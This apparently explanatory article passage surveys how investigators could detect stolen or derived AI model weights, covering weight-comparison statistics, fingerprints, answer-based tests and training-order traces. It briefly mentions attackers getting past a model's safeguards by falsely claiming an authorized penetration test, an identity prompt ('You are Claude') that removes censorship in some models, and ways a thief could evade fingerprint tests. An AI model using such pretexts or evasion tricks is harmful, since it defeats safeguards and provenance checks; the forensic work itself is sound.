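One detail of that attack points slightly away from stolen weights. Lee reports that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by falsely describing their work as an "authorized penetration test", meaning a hacking exercise that the target has agreed to. Attackers who held the weights could have removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and would not have needed the false description. This is weak evidence, because attackers using any open-weight model could have done the same, and the false description may have been easier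 than fine-tuning.

Even if investigators found a tool that was unmistakably in Claude's style, the hackers might have used Claude through a fake account, or used another company's model that had picked up Claude's habits through distillation. Anthropic could check for a fake account by searching its logs for the tool's code. Finding the code would show that the hackers had used Claude as customers. If the code wasn't there, theft would be somewhat more likely, but the hackers might have edited the code or reached Claude through a cloud company that keeps separate records.

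If a stolen model was never released, hardly anyone outside the developer would know which style to look for. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about American companies' internal models than US national security leaders do. It recommends that the government learn about these models before anyone steals them. Investigators could then compare a suspicious tool with what the government knows, but more people would be able to leak the details.

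### Informants and intercepted messages

Unlike electricity data, an insider could reveal where the model came from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that a data centre involves many people, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers. It recommends interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Using a stolen model on one server involves far fewer people. Those who took it and got it running would know its origin, but its daily users might know only a code name.

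*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap and fill the world with disinformation. Human sources already look like the best way to detect a stolen model that never leaves a secure building. IAPS has published a proposal to reward whistleblowers who report violations of export controls. A similar reward might tempt an engineer to report a stolen model, although one in a state programme would be taking an enormous risk.

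Intercepted messages vary greatly in strength as evidence. "We have Fable running here" could refer to stolen weights, an account bought from a reseller, or a distilled model that staff nicknamed Fable. A message that gave the exact size of an unreleased model's files would be much stronger evidence. If it included the weight file's hash, a short code computed from the whole file, the sender had almost certainly handled the file or been in touch with someone who had.

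An intelligence service might have an informant in the laboratory whose sudden jump raised the chance of theft to 17%. If the informant would report a theft half the time when one had happened and 2% of the time when none had, a report would raise the chance to 84%, much more than a second ordinary sign would. But the rate of false reports may be much higher than 2%. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Someone paid for stories about stolen models has a similar reason to invent one.

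People outside government usually hear only the conclusion, not the evidence. Kratsios opened his accusation against Moonshot with "We have information", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), but published no evidence. The information could have been an intercepted message, an informant's report or Anthropic's logs, which differ greatly in reliability. He did not accuse Moonshot of taking the weights, although the administration was already threatening sanctions and had little reason to understate its case. This is mild evidence that, as of July, American officials had not concluded that K3 was a stolen copy.

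## Comparing the weights of two models

Sudden improvements and missing training runs can at most raise suspicion that a company has a stolen model. Comparing the weights of both models gives much stronger evidence, and sometimes lets an examiner calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a match at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. Tests that need the suspect model's weights are called white-box tests, while black-box tests need only its answers.

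### Why related models keep similar weights

Much of a language model consists of hidden units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own list of weights and outputs a single number. Before training, the units in a layer differ only in their random starting weights, which make each one slightly better suited to some functions than to others. Training builds on these differences, so one unit might come to respond to French words in one run, while a different unit or several units do so in another run on the same text.

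Fine-tuning begins after training has established what each unit does. The model already predicts well, so its errors cause only small changes to the weights, and developers usually train with small steps. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original pattern of weights remains. They compared the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 with six models made by further training copies of it. They used cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and is 1 if two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

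| Model made from Llama 2 | Tokens of further training | Cosine similarity to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.93 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 |

In a larger test by the same researchers, unrelated models averaged 0.03. Llemma, a mathematics model, had further training equal to about a third of Llama 2's original training, but its weights still point roughly halfway towards Llama 2's.

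But a similarity of 0.51 isn't a probability, so it doesn't show how often unrelated models score that high by accident. A researcher could measure that by training thousands of unrelated models and comparing each with Llama 2, but nobody can afford to train that many.

### The permutation test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate the probability without training anything. Their null hypothesis (the assumption that the test tries to disprove) is that the weights of models A and B are statistically independent,

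$$H_0: \theta_A \perp \theta_B$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two lists of weights. This holds if each model began from its own random numbers. Two models can be independent in this sense even if they trained on the same data, or if one trained on the other's answers.

The test has four steps:

1. Compare A and B position by position, A's first unit with B's first unit and so on, to get a similarity $s_0$.
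2. Shuffle A's hidden units, carrying each unit's connections along with it. The shuffled copy still gives the same answers as A.
3. Compare the shuffled copy with B in the same way, to get $s_1$.
4. Repeat with new shuffles until there are $T$ scores, and see where $s_0$ ranks among them.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } s_t \ge s_0}{T+1}$$

With 999 shuffles and no equal or higher score, $p$ is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 49 of the shuffles had scored at least as high, $p$ would be 0.05.

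If A and B are unrelated, the order of A's units depends only on its random starting weights, and the same training run was equally likely to produce any of the shuffled copies. The real A therefore has a 1-in-1,000 chance of scoring highest among the 1,000 candidates. But if B began as a copy of A, it inherited A's order. Shuffling A's units destroys that agreement, so the real A scores higher than the shuffled copies.

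This reasoning assumes that A's random initialization did not favour any position in a layer, and that training treated each unit the same way regardless of its position. Standard methods satisfy both assumptions. Training the first units in each layer faster than the last ones would violate the second, but few developers would have a reason to do that.

The test makes no assumptions about B's training. This is useful in a dispute because the accuser knows how it trained its own model, A, and doesn't have to trust the suspect's account of B's training. If B is independent of A, nothing unusual in B's training can raise the chance of a false match.

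Shuffling also makes a crude measure, the plain distance between two models' weights, useful for telling whether the models are related. Earlier researchers had tried this distance and rejected it as unreliable because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues instead compared each pair's distance only with the distances for its own shuffled copies, which separated related from unrelated pairs. They suspect that shuffling puts the distances for different pairs on a common scale.

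The drawback is the amount of computation, since each shuffle means going through billions of weights again. Zhu and colleagues ran 99 shuffles per pair of models, so their lowest possible p-value was 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles.

### Matching units instead of shuffling them

A faster version of the test calculates the similarity of every unit in a layer of A to every unit in the same layer of B, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If B came from A, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random.

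Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units in the layer and $d_i$ is the number of places between unit $i$ and its partner. A perfect match gives $r = 1$, and a random order gives a value close to 0. The distribution of $r$ for random orders is known, so the examiner can convert $r$ into a p-value without any shuffles. Each layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 has 11,008 of these units, so a correlation as high as 0.05 would arise by chance about once in 13 million comparisons.

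Fisher's method then combines the layers. It adds up the logarithms of their p-values,

$$X = -2\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p_l$$

and compares $X$ with its known distribution for $L$ independent tests. If each of 32 layers gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about one in 60 million. The layers do count as independent tests when the models are unrelated, because a developer could shuffle the units in one layer without affecting the others.

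Zhu and colleagues tried these methods on 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. That makes 210 pairs, of which 69 were related and 141 were not. The fast version gave a p-value of less than $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ for every related pair, which is about the smallest number that the computer's standard format can hold. The related pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, which had trained on another 750 billion tokens by their count. For the unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. (Nobody should take $10^{-308}$ literally as the chance of a mistake, since a mislabelled file is far more likely than that.)

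Comparing the models' predictions would have worked much worse. Code Llama is a direct descendant of Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether two companies using the same data and the same recipe could end up with similar weights by accident, as a defendant might claim. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then applied four tests at four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027 and the next lowest was 0.06. In 16 independent tests, a p-value of 0.027 or lower would occur by chance about a third of the time, so this result is no sign of a false match.

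The two models had trained on only 18 billion tokens by the last check, less than 1% of Llama 2's total, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment on finished models. This limitation hardly matters for the permutation test and its fast version, because a mathematical proof already covers them.

### When a thief reorders the units

A thief can defeat these tests with very little computation by reordering the stolen model's units. A's original order then matches the copy no better than any other order. Zhu and colleagues disguised a copy of Llama 2 by reordering and rotating its weights in ways that left its answers unchanged, and the fast tests gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a suspect model was trained independently.

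The robust version of the test relies on a feature of the hidden units in most current language models. Each unit has two lists of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights, and multiplies their results together. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both lists, or the model stops working. The examiner can pair up the units of A and B using only the gate results, pair them again using only the up results, and check whether the two pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if B is a shuffled copy of A, whereas unrelated models produce two different, arbitrary pairings.

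This version gave p-values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ for the disguised copies and for all 69 related pairs. It also works on models of different sizes. Meta made the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by cutting down the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The test matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers of the larger one, and Meta had evidently dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. The test also matched 13 of the 16 layers in an even smaller version.

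This test loses the mathematical guarantee, because nobody has proved that the two pairings are independent when the models are. For instance, in many models, units with large gate results might also tend to have large up results, which could make the pairings agree slightly. In practice, the 141 unrelated pairs again gave evenly spread values. But even if all 141 were independent of one another, finding no false match among them would rule out only false-match rates above about 2%. The huge gap between related and unrelated pairs is more reassuring.

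Zhu and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2. They replaced all the hidden units in one layer with twice as many randomly initialized ones, trained these to imitate the old layer, and repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers. The robust test still matched every retrained layer to Llama 2. The weakest p-value was about $10^{-26}$, for a layer where the imitation had gone badly. This is surprising because the new units started out random. Perhaps imitating a single layer closely leaves little freedom except in the order of the units. A thief who retrained all the layers at once might have a better chance of evading the test, but would also find it harder to preserve the model's abilities.

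None of these tests shows which model came first. A model matches a model derived from it, and two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same original model also match each other.

### Fingerprints from matrix spectra

Another approach is to fingerprint a model by a feature of its weights that reordering can't change. A layer stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying by a matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions. A two-by-two matrix, for example, turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse. The distances from the ellipse's centre to its furthest and nearest points are the matrix's singular values. Bigger matrices have more singular values. The full list is called the matrix's spectrum, and shuffling the rows or columns doesn't change it.

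Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, take their fingerprint from the attention part of the model, which determines how much each earlier token matters to the current one. Every layer has a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and the model multiplies their results together. A thief can therefore multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix $C$ and cancel the change in the other:

$$(W_Q C)(W_K C^{-T})^T = W_Q C C^{-1} W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T$$

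The separate matrices may look different afterwards, but their product is the same. SELF uses the 256 largest singular values of this product in each of the first eight layers. It also uses the 256 largest eigenvalues, a similar stretching factor, of the product $W_Q^T W_K$. The examiner scales the lists to a standard size and adds up the differences between the two models. A total below 24 counts as a match.

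On this scale, Vicuna was 0.9 from Llama 2, and Llemma was 12.7. The closest unrelated model, one from Mistral, was 34.5 away. A drastically pruned version of Llama 2 was 23.3 away, so it only just counted as a match.

In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) present a similar method called GhostSpec and offer an explanation for why spectra survive fine-tuning. They cite earlier research showing that fine-tuning mostly changes the directions with small singular values. The directions with large singular values hold much of what the model learned in its original training, and removing them badly damages its predictions.

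On a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the highest accuracy on that benchmark, so the method will probably do a little worse on new models. However, accuracy was above 99% at any threshold from 22 to 26. SELF failed mainly on a merged model that contained only a small share of its ancestor's weights.

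GhostSpec's thresholds also came from the pairs used to test it, of which there were only 55. In one published comparison, it gave Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and Alibaba's 14-billion-weight Qwen1.5 a worrying similarity of 0.78 out of 1, although the two have no known family connection. The models are similar in size and design, and a spectrum contains far less information than the weights, so unrelated models are more likely to resemble each other.

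A knowledgeable thief could also change the spectra without changing the model's answers. Just before the attention step, the model multiplies each input by a scaling factor. The thief could double some of these factors and halve the weights that receive those inputs. Zhu and colleagues used this kind of rescaling, together with a rotation, against HuRef, an older fingerprint that also uses products of weights. The similarity between Llama 2 and its altered copy fell from 1 to about 0.1, no higher than for some unrelated models. Rescaling should also work against SELF, because halving some rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ changes the spectrum of their product. An examiner who expected this could undo it by multiplying the scaling factors back into the weights before computing the spectra.

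### Fingerprints from internal activity

Some methods compare the two models' internal activity on the same prompts. REEF, an influential example, takes 200 prompts and records the numbers that one layer of each model produces for each prompt. For each model, it builds a table of how similar these numbers are between every pair of prompts, then compares the two tables. The examiner doesn't need to know which units in one model correspond to which in the other, and even heavy fine-tuning changes the tables little.

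Unrelated models may also produce similar tables, and Tang and colleagues found two reasons for this. The first is that the usual formula is biased when there are few prompts and many numbers per prompt. For two sets of random numbers, with 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per prompt, it gave a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. The second is training. Even with the corrected formula, seven unrelated language models had similarities between 0.61 and 0.80, and the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones. Much of the resemblance therefore came from training, probably because models that learn from similar text organise it in similar ways.

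*AttnDiff* tries to find something more distinctive. It changes one word in a prompt, so that parallel lines "always" intersect instead of "never", and measures how the model's attention shifts. Tang and colleagues' own method follows the model's internal state from layer to layer. If $h_l$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $l$, they calculate how far the layer moves it relative to its size,

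$$\rho_l = \frac{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

They also record how $\rho$ changes between neighbouring layers and how far the state has moved from its starting point. Reordering the units changes none of these quantities. Two models may reach similar states by different routes, so in principle the route is better evidence of common descent than the states.

| Method and test | Related cases | Unrelated cases | Related cases matched | Unrelated cases wrongly matched |
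|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnDiff, its developers' test | 36 | 33 | 100% | 24% |
| AttnDiff, Tang and colleagues' test | 98 | 672 | 100% | 71% |
| REEF, Tang and colleagues' test | 98 | 672 | 100% | 100% |
| Trajectories, Tang and colleagues' test | 98 | 672 | 100% | 0% |

SELF recognised 97.9% of related cases on its benchmark when Zhang and colleagues allowed 1% of unrelated cases to match. The benchmarks differ, so this doesn't show whether SELF or the trajectory method is more accurate.

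AttnDiff's error rate also depends on the threshold. Its developers measured the 24% at a threshold of 0.25. At 0.9, it produced no false matches but missed 8 of the 36 related models. Tang and colleagues got far more false matches than the developers did at 0.25, even though they used a threshold of 0.5, which should have produced fewer.

The choice of models may explain this. All 36 related models in AttnDiff's own test came from Llama 2, which seems unusually easy to tell apart from other models. Wang and colleagues found that REEF gave Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 a similarity of only 0.25, but gave Mistral's 7-billion-weight model and the same Qwen2.5 model a similarity of 0.75. Another unrelated model scored 0.83 against Mistral's, close to the 0.85 to 0.89 scored by models that were actually derived from it. Testing a fingerprint mainly on Llama 2 may therefore make it look more reliable than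 it is.

The trajectory method's perfect score also deserves some caution. The 672 unrelated pairs came from seven model families, which can be paired in only 21 ways, and the researchers were testing their own method. AttnDiff also performed much better when its own developers tested it.

Some methods give different results depending on the prompts or tokens chosen, so a dishonest accuser could choose ones that make unrelated models look similar. Zhang and colleagues found that REEF's similarity between Llama 2 and an unrelated Mistral model ranged from 0.20 with one set of questions to 0.68 with sentences from film reviews. They also raised HuRef's similarity between Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5 from 28% to 95% without changing either model, by repeatedly altering the list of tokens HuRef uses and keeping the versions that gave the highest similarity.

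Publishing a fixed list of prompts would prevent this but help thieves. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to look different from their originals on a known set of prompts. This lowered the trajectory similarity almost to −1, the lowest possible score, but the similarity stayed above the threshold of 0.5 on a secret set. It is probably best for a neutral examiner to pick the prompts at random after both sides have handed over their models. SELF avoids the issue because it uses no prompts.

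For a serious accusation, an examiner should prefer Zhu and colleagues' tests, which are at least designed to give a probability. Comparing spectra or trajectories is more useful for finding candidates or checking heavily altered models.

### Scanning thousands of models

A developer that thinks its model was stolen but has no particular suspect might compare it with every model on a model-sharing site. If it checks 10,000 models, all unrelated to its own, and counts any p-value of 0.001 or less as a match, it should expect 10 false matches. A p-value of 0.001 is good evidence against a model the developer already suspected for other reasons, but very weak evidence if the model was the best match out of 10,000.

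The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of comparisons. If the developer wants at most a 1% chance of any false match in the whole scan, each comparison has to reach

$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

The count must include every comparison, not just the ones that looked interesting. If the developer checks 20 of its own models, including unreleased ones, against the 10,000 public models, it makes 200,000 comparisons and the threshold falls to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Comparing all 10,000 public models with one another would make about 50 million pairs and require a threshold of $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Many public models descend from the same few ancestors, so their results depend on one another, but the correction remains valid.

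The permutation test with 99 or 999 shuffles can never reach these thresholds. The fast version reaches them easily, and since the related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' study had p-values below $10^{-300}$, a developer loses almost nothing by setting a strict threshold. Using a threshold of one in a million with the robust version requires its p-values to be accurate at that level, and 141 unrelated pairs are far too few to check this. A developer could reasonably require a p-value below something like $10^{-50}$ from the robust version instead.

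Comparing many pairs of layers can produce false matches by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers in one Llama model with each of the 28 in another, which gave 896 pairs, and accepted matches with p-values below one in 10,000. At that threshold, they would expect 0.09 false matches, so the 28 matches they found are very unlikely to include many false ones.

Fingerprints that give only a similarity score have no p-value to correct for the number of models scanned. If SELF wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models, a scan of 10,000 would produce 100 false matches. At AttnDiff's false-match rate of 24%, there would be 2,400. A developer could still use SELF to shortlist about 100 models and then apply the robust test to those.

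Two models' weights can match after every correction even if no theft occurred. If the developer built its model on an open-weight one, its model will match every other model built on the same one. The developer would have to compare the suspect model with the open-weight model as well, and show that the suspect is closer to the developer's own model than to the open-weight one.

### Getting hold of the suspect's weights

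All these methods require the weights of the suspect's model, or at least access to the model's internal activity. Getting this access is easy if the suspect has published its model, as in the disputes over Miqu, Pangu and Solar. If the suspect only sells the model's answers, an examiner would need the suspect's cooperation or a court order.

Investigators can use ZEN, a tool built by researchers at Georgia Tech, to examine a model that a company has shipped inside a product. ZEN takes a snapshot of a computer's memory while an AI system is running and extracts the model's mathematical structure and the code that defines it. It then compares these with a database of known open-source models. If it finds a match, it identifies the changes and generates software patches, which investigators can use to rebuild a working replica.

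In tests on 21 models, including Llama 3 and the image-recognition model YOLOv10, ZEN traced every customised version to the right original. Some of these versions differed from their originals by more than 83%. With only 21 successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

ZEN would help a customer or investigator who controls the machine running the model, but not someone examining a chatbot on the suspect's own servers, because outsiders cannot read those servers' memory. A database of open-source models also would not include a stolen frontier model, so its developer would have to supply a fingerprint for comparison.

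### Distilled models count as independent

Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis is true of a distilled model that started from fresh random weights, so their test should give an unremarkable p-value. A more powerful version of the test would give the same result.

A distilled model that started from an existing model has weights that match that model's, not those of the model whose answers it was trained on. DeepSeek made one of its small models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of only 3.4 between the small model and the original Qwen model, far below the threshold of 24. An examiner would correctly conclude that the weights came from Alibaba, but would learn nothing about R1's part. Any remaining evidence of that would be in the small model's answers.

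## Identifying a model from its answers alone

A company that sells access to a model through a website or an API can keep the weights private, but outsiders can still send the model questions or collect text it has produced. Black-box tests must rely on these outputs, and the suspected company can interfere with the tests, for example by adding hidden instructions to every prompt.

### Asking the model who made it

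The easiest test is to ask the model its name. When users tried this with Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, it credited OpenAI in one answer and linked to OpenAI's developer pages in another. iFlytek denied that Spark was a renamed ChatGPT and attributed the answers to similar training data, according to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024).

Li and colleagues tested 27 models, and seven misidentified themselves. Those models' answers differed substantially from the answers of the models they named, so Li and colleagues concluded that the names were hallucinated. The comparison is good evidence that the seven aren't renamed copies, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model could learn a name from a modest number of another model's answers and otherwise keep its own style.

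Later surveys found that many models sometimes give a wrong name. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found this in 36 of 102 models, and *Who do LLMs self identify as* in about 60% of 190. The shares probably differ partly because some researchers asked each model more times. In the largest survey, the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers, so a single screenshot is very weak evidence of a model's origin.

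Most of the wrong names that models gave for themselves in *STEMMA* (2026) belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Distillation would produce this pattern, since distillers want answers from the best models, but so would training on ordinary web text, since people write about those companies the most. Inferring distillation from a wrong name would also implicate unlikely models such as Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered one Chinese prompt as ChatGPT and another as DeepSeek.

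A correct name is also no evidence that a model wasn't stolen, because a thief can set the name with one line of hidden instructions or a little fine-tuning. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without such instructions, to identify themselves. They got the family right but not the version, so even an unaltered stolen copy might not reveal which model the thief took.

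A model that calls itself Claude nearly every time deserves more attention. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tests whether anything else comes with the name. The experimenters gave seven models, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, a one-line instruction that assigned them an identity, then checked whether their behaviour changed, partly by asking them about six topics that China censors. In the Russian news report *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*, Antipov (2026) describes the instruction "You are Claude" as removing the censorship in the Chinese models.

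This is some evidence of training on Claude's answers. But a model could also have learned from public discussion that Claude answers such questions, and then imitated Claude. The evidence would be stronger if the prompt "You are Claude" worked much better than "You are Gemini".

### Comparing the most likely next words

A better approach is to give both models the same prompts and measure how similar their predictions are. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, use 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". The prompts cover geography, science, computer code, Chinese history and other subjects. For each prompt, the examiner lists the 20 tokens that each model considers most likely to come next, and calculates the overlap

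$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on both lists}}{\text{tokens on at least one list}}$$

If the lists share 10 tokens, $J$ is 10/30, or 0.33. The models' similarity is the average $J$ over all 250 prompts. Some tokens are common after almost any prompt, so the researchers also calculate a corrected score by subtracting the overlap between one model's list for one prompt and the other model's list for a different prompt.

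They tried this on 32 open-weight models whose histories are mostly known.

| How the two models are related | Average similarity | Corrected | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Larger and smaller members of one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
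| No known connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The top row suggests that theft is hard to prove from answers alone, because models that shared data but no weights were more alike than models that shared weights. The top two rows have only three pairs each, so their exact order may be luck. But GPT-2 and Meta's OPT are another example of similarity without shared weights. Different companies trained them separately on overlapping web text, and they scored 0.40.

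Wu and colleagues also tested whether the method could find a model's parent. They took five small models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and ranked 33 candidate parents by their similarity to each one. The true parent ranked first in one case and second in the other four. In those four, the top-ranked model was usually a close relative of the parent, such as its chat version. In the successful case, the method picked a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, whereas a guess based on size and vocabulary would have picked the general-purpose one.

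The ranking always has a winner, even if the true parent isn't on the list. When the researchers removed the parent, a model from the same developer came first every time. After they removed the close relatives too, the winner's lead over the runner-up shrank to less than 1% in four of the five cases. A tiny lead may therefore mean that the parent is missing, but nobody has established a threshold. This uncertainty matters most when the parent was never released.

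For these rankings, the researchers read the lists from a layer just before the output, which requires access to the weights. Lists from the output worked slightly better. Given one pair of models from the same family and one from different families, the same-family pair scored higher 90% of the time, or 87% with only the top five tokens. An API that reveals five likely tokens is therefore enough to make the comparison. But because the method gets about one comparison in ten wrong, a scan of thousands of models would rank many unrelated models above the real relative.

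Compressing a stolen model does little to hide its origin. Rounding each weight to one byte gave a similarity score of 0.92 with the original, and rounding to half a byte gave 0.82 to 0.85. The highest score between any two different models was 0.81, for a Qwen model and its chat version.

Some similarity tests do give a p-value, but it can be badly wrong. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked an earlier test on two Pythia models that a non-profit group had trained separately on almost the same text. The two models had a similarity score of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a model fine-tuned from it. The test would have classified the separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000, because it compared their similarity with that of models from other developers, none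 of which shared nearly as much training data with them.

More prompts wouldn't solve this. If two different histories can lead to the same answers, no score calculated from the answers alone can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to choose which models to investigate further, and warn against treating it as "standalone proof of a specific training history".

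### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order in which a model saw its training text. Developers normally shuffle that text at random, so two developers would almost never use the same order. A model remembers text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, and any model derived from it should inherit this faint pattern. An independently trained model can match the order only by chance, even if it trained on exactly the same text.

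The test has four steps:

1. The developer picks a large random sample of passages from its training data and notes when the model trained on each.
2. It measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage.
3. It divides this by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easier to predict than others for any model.
4. It calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the training order.

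For a correlation $r$ over $n$ passages, the examiner calculates

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up the p-value in a standard table. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With $r = 0.01$ and 10,000 passages, $t$ is 1 and the p-value is an unimpressive 0.16. With a million passages, $t$ is 10 and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$.

The researchers tried this on 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers have published the training order. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or lower for 25 of the 29 Pythia versions, and below $10^{-4}$ for all 12 OLMo versions. The test clearly missed three models, whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting text, so a thief who evaded the test this way would have damaged the model. Models unrelated to Pythia all had p-values above 0.1. The test also exposed a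 labelling error in one popular Pythia model, which matched the training order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

The pattern can survive extensive further training. After an OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, a test for the pattern from its first pass through the data still gave a p-value below $10^{-4}$, though this required 256 million tokens of test passages.

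The choice of reference model can greatly affect the p-value. In one comparison on 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3, and $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with a separately trained model from the same family. A frontier developer may well have a suitable reference model, such as an earlier model that it trained from scratch on similar data.

Few companies will reveal the probabilities that step 2 needs. The examiner can estimate them by giving the suspect model the start of each passage and checking whether it continues with the right token. For one OLMo model, testing three million passages with one answer each gave a p-value of 0.00016. Using four answers per passage lowered it to below 0.000001.

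The test costs little. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate $179 for a larger one, at the May 2025 prices of one of OpenAI's small models. The 56 million requests that larger test would take are a bigger problem. Even three million requests is close to what Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending to Claude, and the suspect could notice the traffic and block it. A chatbot that wraps every prompt in its own instructions might also refuse to continue a passage naturally.

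If the suspect's model is unavailable but text it produced is public, the developer can repeat the last part of its own model's training several times from a saved version, with the data in a new order each time. Text from the original model, or one derived from it, should be slightly more probable under the original than under the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and two retrained copies, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. Repeating the last 1% of a $200 million training run would cost about $2 million a copy. The developer can avoid retraining by counting phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, but this requires at least hundreds of thousands of tokens.

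Unlike a comparison of weights, this test can show which model came first, because a model that existed before the developer's training run can't contain traces of the random order of that run's data. The accuser must prove that the order is genuine, because a dishonest company could invent one by sorting passages by the probabilities the suspect model assigns to them. Depositing a dated record of the order with a third party before any dispute would prevent this. Since developers rarely want to reveal their training data, the researchers suggest disclosing the order of only a part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

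A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on the developer's training run in some way. Usually the suspect has inherited the developer's weights, but heavy distillation might conceivably pass on a faint trace of the training data's order. The published experiments covered fine-tuned and averaged models, so they don't settle whether distillation can do this.

### Signatures in the output probabilities

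Shortly before choosing a token, a model has reduced everything so far to a list of $d$ numbers. It rescales the list to a fixed length, then multiplies it by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta), \qquad \lVert \hat{x} \rVert = 1$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rescaled list, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stretch and shift it, $W$ is the matrix, and $\ell$ is the list of scores. All lists of length 1 form a sphere, and the rest of the formula stretches that sphere into an ellipse. A toy model with two internal numbers and three tokens could only produce scores on one ellipse in three-dimensional space. For a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the ellipse has 8,192 dimensions in a 128,256-dimensional space.

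Every model has its own ellipse, and the chance that another model's output falls on it is negligible. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) identify the source of an output by reversing the formula and checking whether the result has length 1. In a test with four open-weight models, the true source was always closest by several orders of magnitude. The method could even distinguish the final version of one model from a version saved slightly earlier in training. It needs the full probabilities for only one token of an answer.

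The signature would also be hard to fake, for instance by someone who wanted to frame another company. The forger would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The researchers estimate that the requests for this would cost more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years with current methods.

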